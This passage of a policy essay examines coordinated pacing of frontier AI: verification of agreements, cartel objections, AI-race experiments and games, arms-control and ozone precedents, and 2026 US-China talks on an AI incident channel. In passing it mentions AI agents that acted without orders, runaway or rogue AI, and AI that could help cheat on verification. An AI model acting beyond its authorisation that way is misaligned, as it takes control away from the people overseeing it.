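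The strongest argument for deliberate effort is that the desire for an agreement could come much faster than the equipment needed to verify it. Baker and his colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. A disaster involving AI might do the same. Baker and his colleagues write that governments would then choose from either "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies", depending on how much work people had done beforehand. Ordinary commerce will supply some of the parts, since cloud customers already want chips that keep their data confidential, but it probably won't supply the monitoring equipment itself.

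*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists verification methods that will be useful later only if research on them begins early. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build methods that can withstand highly capable AI helping someone cheat. A verification system that works in 2027 might therefore fail a few years later. Better chips and algorithms will also make violations possible with less equipment. Baker and his colleagues conclude that verification probably can't stop a given capability from eventually spreading, but it can give people time to understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before everyone has those systems.

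Verification also can't show which rules would make AI safe. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit on a test for dangerous abilities, even though the test measured those abilities poorly. Research on better tests is therefore part of the work on verification.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Critics suspect that coordination would mainly protect the leading companies. The American Conservative argues that only large companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, and that Amodei's plan would create a cartel. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responded by citing the economist George Stigler's decades-old argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's fears may be sincere, but notes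 that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei partly concedes this point when he says that an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A common speed limit would tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, so the leaders would have good reason to like it. Such a rule can enrich Anthropic and still reduce the risk to everyone else, but the companies' stake in it is a good reason not to let them write it.

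The burden on small companies depends on where the rule begins to apply. Baker and his colleagues would exempt anyone using fewer than thousands of advanced chips, and think it may be practical to start at hundreds of thousands. A startup too small to afford an auditor would therefore be exempt, because it couldn't afford that many chips. The objection is more serious for a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, or for companies that release large models openly, which can't withdraw a model once others have copied it.

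The companies' request for relief from competition law attracts similar suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose another way to organise talks about safety. If companies may agree to release fewer models, it will be hard to stop them from also agreeing on prices. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei himself considers regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective way to set a pace, partly because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. If the law set the pace, companies wouldn't need a private agreement with their competitors. But legislation is slow, so Amodei wants voluntary standards in the meantime, and those could still conflict with competition law.

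### Cheats and less careful rivals

Another objection is that an agreement gives the advantage to whoever breaks it, which is true if nobody checks. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, joint slowing is worth 3 to each developer and racing alone is worth 5. But if the other developer discovers the cheating early and races too, both get 1. If *q* is the chance of early discovery, cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is above one half. Moderately good verification can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But this fails if a head start of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, because discovery would come too late. Anyone who shares his view should want an agreement to begin well before superintelligence is within reach, and to limit the chips a cheater would need.

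Even if no signatory cheats, a careful country might lose its lead to a careless one that never signed an agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, considers Chinese victory the greatest risk from AI. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their large advantage in computing power. Amodei therefore wants to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China. Zvi agrees that the US has room for reasonable precautions, because it is well ahead and has other ways to restrain China.

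This is a decent reply for a modest slowdown, since a country with a year's lead can give up a few months of it. But the measures that protect the lead may make a wider agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The Global Times' reaction suggests that at least some people in China saw the plan as an attempt to keep their country behind. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes starting a United Nations process to design verification that can work between rivals who have little trust in each other.

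The checks could also do harm. Inspectors might steal a model, and a government that can monitor every large data centre, or switch it off remotely, has dangerous power. Baker and his colleagues suggest leaving small computing projects alone and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also think verification could lead the US to loosen the chip controls that China resents. The US currently restricts sales to whole countries because it can't see how buyers use the chips. If buyers could prove they used them only for permitted work, it might allow some of those sales, so verification research could be worthwhile even to a government that expects no treaty.

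## How people behave in simulated AI races

The formal models in earlier sections assume that each side works out what is best for itself and does it. Real people may be more trusting or more reckless. Researchers have tested this by asking volunteers to run companies and governments in simulated AI races.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each participant ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both members of a pair chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Races lasted between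 nine and ten rounds on average.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. Choosing Unsafe in half the rounds halved that chance. Both players faced this risk if they tied, but an outright loser did not.

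Table 10 shows how many points players could expect if they made the same choice in every round.

**Table 10. Expected points for one player from a whole race**

| Maximum chance of a setback | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

The first row is Deadlock, because the payoff is slightly higher when both players race than when both hold back. The other two rows are stag hunts. At 60 per cent, Safe is the better choice only if a player is at least 68 per cent confident that the rival will also choose it. At 90 per cent, 3 per cent confidence is enough.

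The participants hardly responded to this difference. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and with their sample size a gap of ten percentage points would probably have shown up. People who took bigger gambles in an earlier task did not choose Unsafe more often.

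Even the gap between 64 and 56 per cent may not be an effect of the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 per cent risk later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent risk. The gap is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

These results count against the idea that self-interest restrains developers more as the danger grows. However, Table 10 leaves out a good reason to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice raises the player's expected total from 59 points to about 99. Players therefore have a reason to keep undercutting each other, much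 as Armstrong's teams do. They might have shown more restraint if small leads had been worth little.

### Answering a rival in kind

People tended to copy their rivals. A player who had just chosen Safe might have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had also chosen Safe. Based on the estimates in the main analysis, that chance would rise to about 65 per cent if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

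In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the figure is only 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It may therefore miss some real retaliation, because two people who keep provoking each other look just like a reckless pair.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players chose Safe, someone with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57 per cent chance when a full step behind and 43 per cent when a step ahead. This effect is barely significant in one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. After both chose Unsafe, players who were ahead seem to have taken slightly more risks than those behind.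 One reason may be that people get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who like to choose it.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns are more likely to be due to chance. The copying is easier to believe, because experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have often found the same thing. The experiment only slightly supports the prediction in Roussel and colleagues' model that laggards will cut corners.

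To see how copying might become established, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of 100 players who could follow one of four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice, or open with Unsafe and then copy. Players tended to switch to strategies that earned more, and sometimes switched at random.

When players responded strongly to earnings, always choosing Unsafe took over at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the strategy that took over was to open with Unsafe and then copy the other player, and at 90 per cent it was to open with Safe and then copy. Always choosing Safe never did well, because one Unsafe choice is enough to beat it. A willingness to retaliate can therefore keep both players safe if the risk is high and both open with Safe. In the experiment itself, people who opened with Unsafe were somewhat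 more likely to choose it later.

This version of the simulation predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90 per cent, which is far from what people did. In the version that fits the data best, players respond very weakly to earnings. When they compare their own strategy with one that earns 10 points more, they switch only about 52 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore shows what copying could do among players who care about their earnings, but it is poor evidence that the participants cared about theirs.

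Language models would not be good substitutes for the volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same race and found that the models followed extreme policies, while people's choices varied more.

### Playing governments and companies

In *Intelligence Rising*, a much richer game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, in which every team takes up to two policy actions and decides what research to fund. Teams can negotiate, spy on each other and keep some of their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

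*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, insurers, think-tank researchers and employees of AI companies, and in at least ten games most of them worked in AI development or governance.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a "few games" (they give no exact number), and that at least one team usually broke the agreement. Some groups paused before anyone reached AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that had the most advanced AI ready ever delayed deploying it because of an imminent danger, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Companies often urged everyone to take safety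 seriously while neglecting it in their own research.

The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and backed their agreements with strict verification. Firm government control also helped, and companies usually cooperated only after a government had nationalised or partnered with them. Negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, usually failed. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman fear China might.

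When companies in the game made all their research public, they still almost always raced to advance it. This is some evidence against Li Gan's model, in which laboratories that published everything immediately would slow down. However, the companies in the game could still win by being first to deploy.

These findings rest largely on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in forms after only 17 of the 43 games. Each wrote a separate list of lessons before they compared conclusions, but they had been exchanging experiences for years. A facilitator who expects races to end badly may also choose worse outcomes for moves whose results are uncertain, and will probably remember the games that ended badly.

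Some of the lessons follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act, and sped up AI progress to surprise the players. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will cheat, and tells it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. The lesson that verification makes treaties last is therefore partly an assumption of the game. A game also ends within hours, so a team that breaks its word in the last turn never has to deal with the others again.

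The players knew a lot about AI risk and still failed to cooperate, but their task was to do what they thought a president or chief executive would do. The games therefore mainly show what well-informed people expect of leaders. The players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. Their expectations may be wrong, especially about China, since most of them came from Europe and the United States and found Chinese roles harder to play.

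RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises that relied more on participants' judgement than on the rules of a race. In the scenario described by Girven, who works on the exercises, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already. Participants who stressed the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Participants also disagreed about how much a country would gain by being first, which affected how willing they were to risk a crisis to help American developers. These disagreements suggest that a government's response could depend heavily on who is advising it.

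### When players can talk

Participants in the race experiment had no way to make each other promises. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found more cooperation in an experiment where talking was central. The 126 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some could chat with it before every round, and others only before the first round of each series. As in the race, participants didn't know which round would be the last.

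People cooperated with the chatbot at a high rate, which at first was about the same as in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, where 108 people played one another. The chatbot experiment and the race experiment both put volunteers in an artificial situation with little to lose, so there is no reason to dismiss the hopeful result of the first and keep the gloomy result of the second.

Conversation is not the only possible explanation for the difference, however. Two players who both chose Unsafe in the race earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe, and lost out only if a setback came at the end. In a prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Anwar and Georgalos's players also had no winner's prize to compete for. And a chatbot may be an unusually agreeable partner, and so a poor stand-in for a rival government. The missing experiment is a race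 in which people can talk. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding ways for players to commit themselves, monitor each other or slow down together.

### From volunteers to leaders

A prize of £2 can't reproduce the temptation of winning an AI race or the fear of a catastrophe. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or more eager to win. Chief executives and presidents are also unusual people, who reached their positions by competing successfully. They have advisers and months to think, while the volunteers had two minutes for each choice.

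Probably the most important difference from a real AI race is that a setback in the experiment cost players their own winnings and left their rival unharmed. If setbacks had hurt both players, each would have had a reason to help the other be careful, but caution would also have been less useful against a careless rival. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

The evidence on repeated play is easier to apply to real developers, who also watch each other for years and adjust. If they copy what they see, as people in many experiments do, pacing could sustain itself roughly as Fudenberg and Koh describe. But they could also copy a single breach, or something that only looks like one. Communication might limit that damage by letting the accused side explain itself. Teams in *Intelligence Rising* talked constantly and still deceived each other, though, so communication seems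 to need enough verification to make lying risky.

The studies support the claim that rivals who can't make or check promises won't reliably hold back just because racing is dangerous. This is evidence against self-interest alone solving the problem. But the studies don't show that coordination will fail by default, because the default also includes regulators, diplomats, worried employees and public pressure. The race experiment had none of these, and *Intelligence Rising* had them only as its players and facilitators imagined them. Someone who gave a default solution a 50 per cent chance might reasonably lower that a little, but would need evidence about real governments and companies to change it much.

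## What states have agreed, on earlier technologies and on AI

Governments have tried before to restrain technologies that endangered everyone but were useful to whoever had them. Four well-known attempts are nuclear arms control, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Biological Weapons Convention and the climate agreements. They give some idea of how much governments do by default and how much depends on people who work for an agreement, and they help in judging what the United States and China agreed about AI in 2026.

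### Nuclear weapons

The US and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but each also wanted better weapons than the other. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 strengthened their desire to avoid war. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took half a day to arrive, and within eight months the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Neither had to give up any weapons for it. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had been urging such a link before the crisis, but the crisis probably did more to bring it about.

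Limits on weapons took much longer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, after fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists organised petitions, and parents campaigned against radioactive strontium in milk. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests, and the US began a large research programme on detection the following year. In August 1963, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the US and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Both went on to conduct more tests underground than they had in the air.

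The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, 27 years after the first atomic bomb. The agreement capped missile launchers, because satellites could count them, but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,000, partly because later treaties allowed inspectors onto bases and partly because the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

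Fear of war would probably have produced the hotline without any campaigners, though perhaps later. The test ban seems less likely to have happened without them, because many American generals opposed it. Public alarm and years of work on detection made it easier for President Kennedy to overrule the generals.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it was meant to eliminate. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by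 about 2040.

Self-interest explains much of this success. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that Americans would gain far more from less skin cancer than they would lose by giving up CFCs, even if no other country followed. So for the US, the situation was close to Harmony, a game in which restraint is best whatever others do. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986, possibly because a worldwide rule would create a market for its substitutes.

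Organised work mattered too. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued the US government in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, pressed reluctant countries to negotiate. The negotiators also changed the incentives. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

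Checking compliance was fairly easy, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The US and several other rich countries had already banned CFCs in most spray cans and would probably have cut them anyway, so the treaty's main achievement was to bring in the other countries.

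### Biological weapons

Many military planners considered biological weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones. President Nixon gave up the American programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, after scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued against it. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention was ready to sign by April 1972, partly because it included no inspections.

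The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but they learned the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people by the time Russia admitted to it in 1992, so even a very large project can stay mostly hidden for well over a decade if its staff are afraid to talk.

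Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If they believed this, the two countries were in a stag hunt that inspections might have solved. Negotiators later drafted inspection rules, but the US rejected them in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets and its biodefence research. The convention may still have discouraged other countries from starting programmes. But the US gave up biological weapons because it had little use for them, and the convention did not stop the Soviet Union from pursuing them.

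### Climate change

Each country pays for its own cuts in greenhouse gases, while most of the benefit goes to others. Climate change is therefore close to a prisoner's dilemma with nearly 200 players. It has also attracted a great deal of organised work, including scientific assessments that began in 1988, yearly UN conferences and mass protests. Countries can check each other's emissions reasonably well from records of fuel use, but they have been unwilling to punish one another. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the US never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and the US has left it twice. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

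Forecasts of future warming have nevertheless come down since 2015, largely because solar power, wind power and batteries became cheap. German subsidies, which environmentalists had campaigned for, helped start the fall in solar prices, and Chinese manufacturers seeking profit pushed prices down further. So work on climate change seems to have achieved more by making clean energy cheaper than by persuading countries to make sacrifices.

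### How AI compares

**Table 11. Four earlier problems and advanced AI**

| Problem | What a country gains by holding out | How well others can check | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Military advantage | Well for missiles, badly for stored warheads | Mainly two governments |
| Ozone | Slightly cheaper refrigeration and spray cans | Well | At first, a few producing countries |
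| Biological weapons | Little, if it has nuclear weapons | Badly | Any country with good laboratories |
| Climate change | Cheaper energy | Fairly well | Most large economies |
| Advanced AI | Possibly a decisive advantage | Perhaps well for large data centres, badly for algorithms | Mainly two governments and a few companies |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons, because the temptation to cheat is large and two governments matter far more than the rest. Large data centres are a little like missile launchers, since each side can find and count the other's. Work on better algorithms is more like the Soviet anthrax programme, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. A limit on chips alone might therefore have the same weakness as the 1972 limit on launchers.

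Arms control could also survive some cheating, because a country that hid a hundred warheads from a rival with thousands would gain almost nothing. If Aschenbrenner is right, an agreement on superintelligence could survive far less cheating.

The most hopeful comparison is with CFCs, because a handful of companies dominated their production, as a handful now make nearly all of the most capable AI models. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell substitutes to the same customers. To do the same, AI companies would need a safer kind of AI that was nearly as useful, and nobody yet knows how to build one at the highest levels of capability. By the end of the 1980s, governments also mostly agreed on what CFCs did to ozone, while many officials still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

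The other difficulty is speed. The hotline took eight months and required neither side to give up anything important. The biological weapons treaty took less than three years and had no checks on compliance. The test ban took nine years from Nehru's appeal, and the ozone treaty took 13 from the first warning. None of the four histories includes an agreement that required states to give up something important, had good checks on compliance, and was reached within a year or two, which is about how long Amodei thinks the world may have.

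In each case, countries went about as far as their own interests allowed. Organised work affected how soon they got there and sometimes changed those interests, as the payments to poorer countries did for ozone. This is some evidence that coordination is neither hopeless nor automatic, since the countries were often rivals and still reached agreements, but rarely without years of pushing by people who wanted them.

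### Why the sample is biased

Civilisation's survival is weaker evidence than it seems that the superpowers managed the danger of nuclear war well, because nobody would be writing histories of arms control if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in a war that destroyed civilisation. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent in each of the last 80 years, the chance of avoiding it for the whole period would have been only about 45 per cent, but people looking back after avoiding it would still see a perfect record.

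The choice of these four cases also biases the evidence in the other direction. All four led to treaties, which diplomats and campaigners worked to bring about. A problem that self-interest solved before anyone called a conference would have left no treaty to study, so the list probably exaggerates how often organised work is necessary. It also leaves out technologies for which governments have never agreed binding limits, such as hacking tools. Even without these biases, four cases would be too few for a reliable success rate, so they are more useful as evidence about which conditions helped.

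### The summits in Beijing and Washington

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the poor result to mismatched delegations. The US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that by September 2026, the two governments had gone more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

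Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try AI talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement, and took this as a sign that the two sides were not equally ready. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reports. In July, officials had still not settled who would attend or what they would discuss.

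Relations over AI got worse in the meantime. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, which China denied. Twelve days later, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. He said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports both events. A government might use such notifications to warn of a rogue AI, or to explain that something its own AI did was not an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

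Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

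The leaders sounded further apart than the announcements suggested. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*), and said that week that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

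Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel between the two governments to work, each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

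### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what the US wanted from the talks. He expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. But he added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

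Six days later, the US announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Those companies had been able to rent computing power they couldn't legally buy. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting of about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the scope and operation of the incident channel were still unclear.

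The most specific new result was an understanding about weapons. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take "major military actions" on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China may well accept Bessent's version, but Xinhua's wording doesn't commit it to anything about weapons.

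In 2024, President Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding extends this to other military decisions, but without defining a "major" action or providing a way to check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents do. Keeping people involved could therefore put a country at a disadvantage in a war, and each side might doubt that the other would accept the delay.

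At the same summit, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it almost completely good, but added that "we have to be careful".

Beijing revealed after the September summit that the Pentagon and China's defence ministry are also working on a memorandum to prevent military accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

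### Agreements on incidents and agreements on speed

None of the three summits of 2026 produced a public agreement to limit how fast the United States or China develops AI. The United States' position was that it would not slow down and would keep its lead. China talked more about safety but objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. Tom's Hardware describes China as less keen than American companies on pacing AI development, which China thinks others could use to hold back its developers.

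An agreement on incidents requires much less. A country that reports an accident may reveal something embarrassing or useful to its rival, but in return it is less likely to suffer retaliation for an attack it didn't order. MacCarthy and Schonander want the whole dialogue to avoid concessions. They endorse a proposal by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for "parallel" action, in which each country shares what it knows and adopts whatever precautions it considers worthwhile, regardless of what the other does. On their account, the Biden–Xi statement was an example of this, since the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy but would each have followed it anyway.

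This approach suits problems that resemble Harmony, and it may help in a stag hunt if each side learns that the other is also afraid. But it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't make either country's restraint depend on the other's. It also leaves out what Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* most want governments to make possible.

The channel is therefore only weak evidence that the two countries will eventually agree on speed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such an agreement. She also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the two governments would set up an incident channel if they were later going to agree on speed, and a 70 per cent chance if they were never going to. Learning about the channel should then raise her estimate only to about 24 per cent.

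A channel could still help bring about a later agreement. Duettmann and colleagues recommended in 2018 that rivals start with concrete issues where less is at stake, to create precedents and infrastructure for harder ones. The 1963 hotline came only weeks before the test ban, although the ban had been under discussion for years. Handling a few AI incidents together could also give officials some of the trust they need to accept imperfect inspections.

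Channels between the US and China have been fragile, however. The two countries signed an agreement in 1998 to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. Meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). China suspended climate talks with the US over the same visit. It seems to have seen the earlier AI dialogue much as it saw those climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). If China sees the new AI dialogue the same way, it could suspend the dialogue in a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would most need to know whether an AI incident was an accident.

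### Where the incident channel came from

Shared interest probably made the channel possible. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals who distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Both would lose if that happened. Washington also has an interest of its own. Former officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* say the talks could help it learn about China's progress and weaknesses. But these interests already existed in 2025, when the two governments held no official talks on AI, so they don't explain why the channel came in 2026.

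Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the Hugging Face attack in July can't explain it. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the turning point to be 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations that wanted to fix such flaws, but none of them was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had reason to fear an American capability it couldn't examine, and Washington had reason to worry about who might build something similar.

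The summer's incidents better explain what the dialogue came to cover. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. By September, the US was proposing a way to report incidents, and reports of the plan emphasised AI systems that act without orders. Officials could easily have changed their emphasis because OpenAI's agents had just acted without orders. But the general idea of a mechanism for handling AI crises was older. MacCarthy and Schonander's article of 14 July, published before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, discusses Triolo's suggestion of a "crisis management mechanism" covering cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and stolen models. The article doesn't mention runaway agents as part of his suggestion.

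Unofficial diplomacy may also have contributed. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a "track II" dialogue on AI and national security, which brings together experts and former officials who don't speak for their governments. At the end of another dialogue, in October 2025, American and Chinese participants agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to its statement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Bessent gave his November speech to the same committee, so he had at least some contact with people who organise such meetings, but this is very weak evidence that they gave him the idea.

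Some of the explanation may have little to do with AI. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI issues. Bessent and He were leading the trade talks. Officials announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met in Washington (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*). Presidents who meet several times a year need something to announce, and a channel that limits neither country's AI programme is an easy choice. Before the summit, however, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI (Asia Times (2026)).

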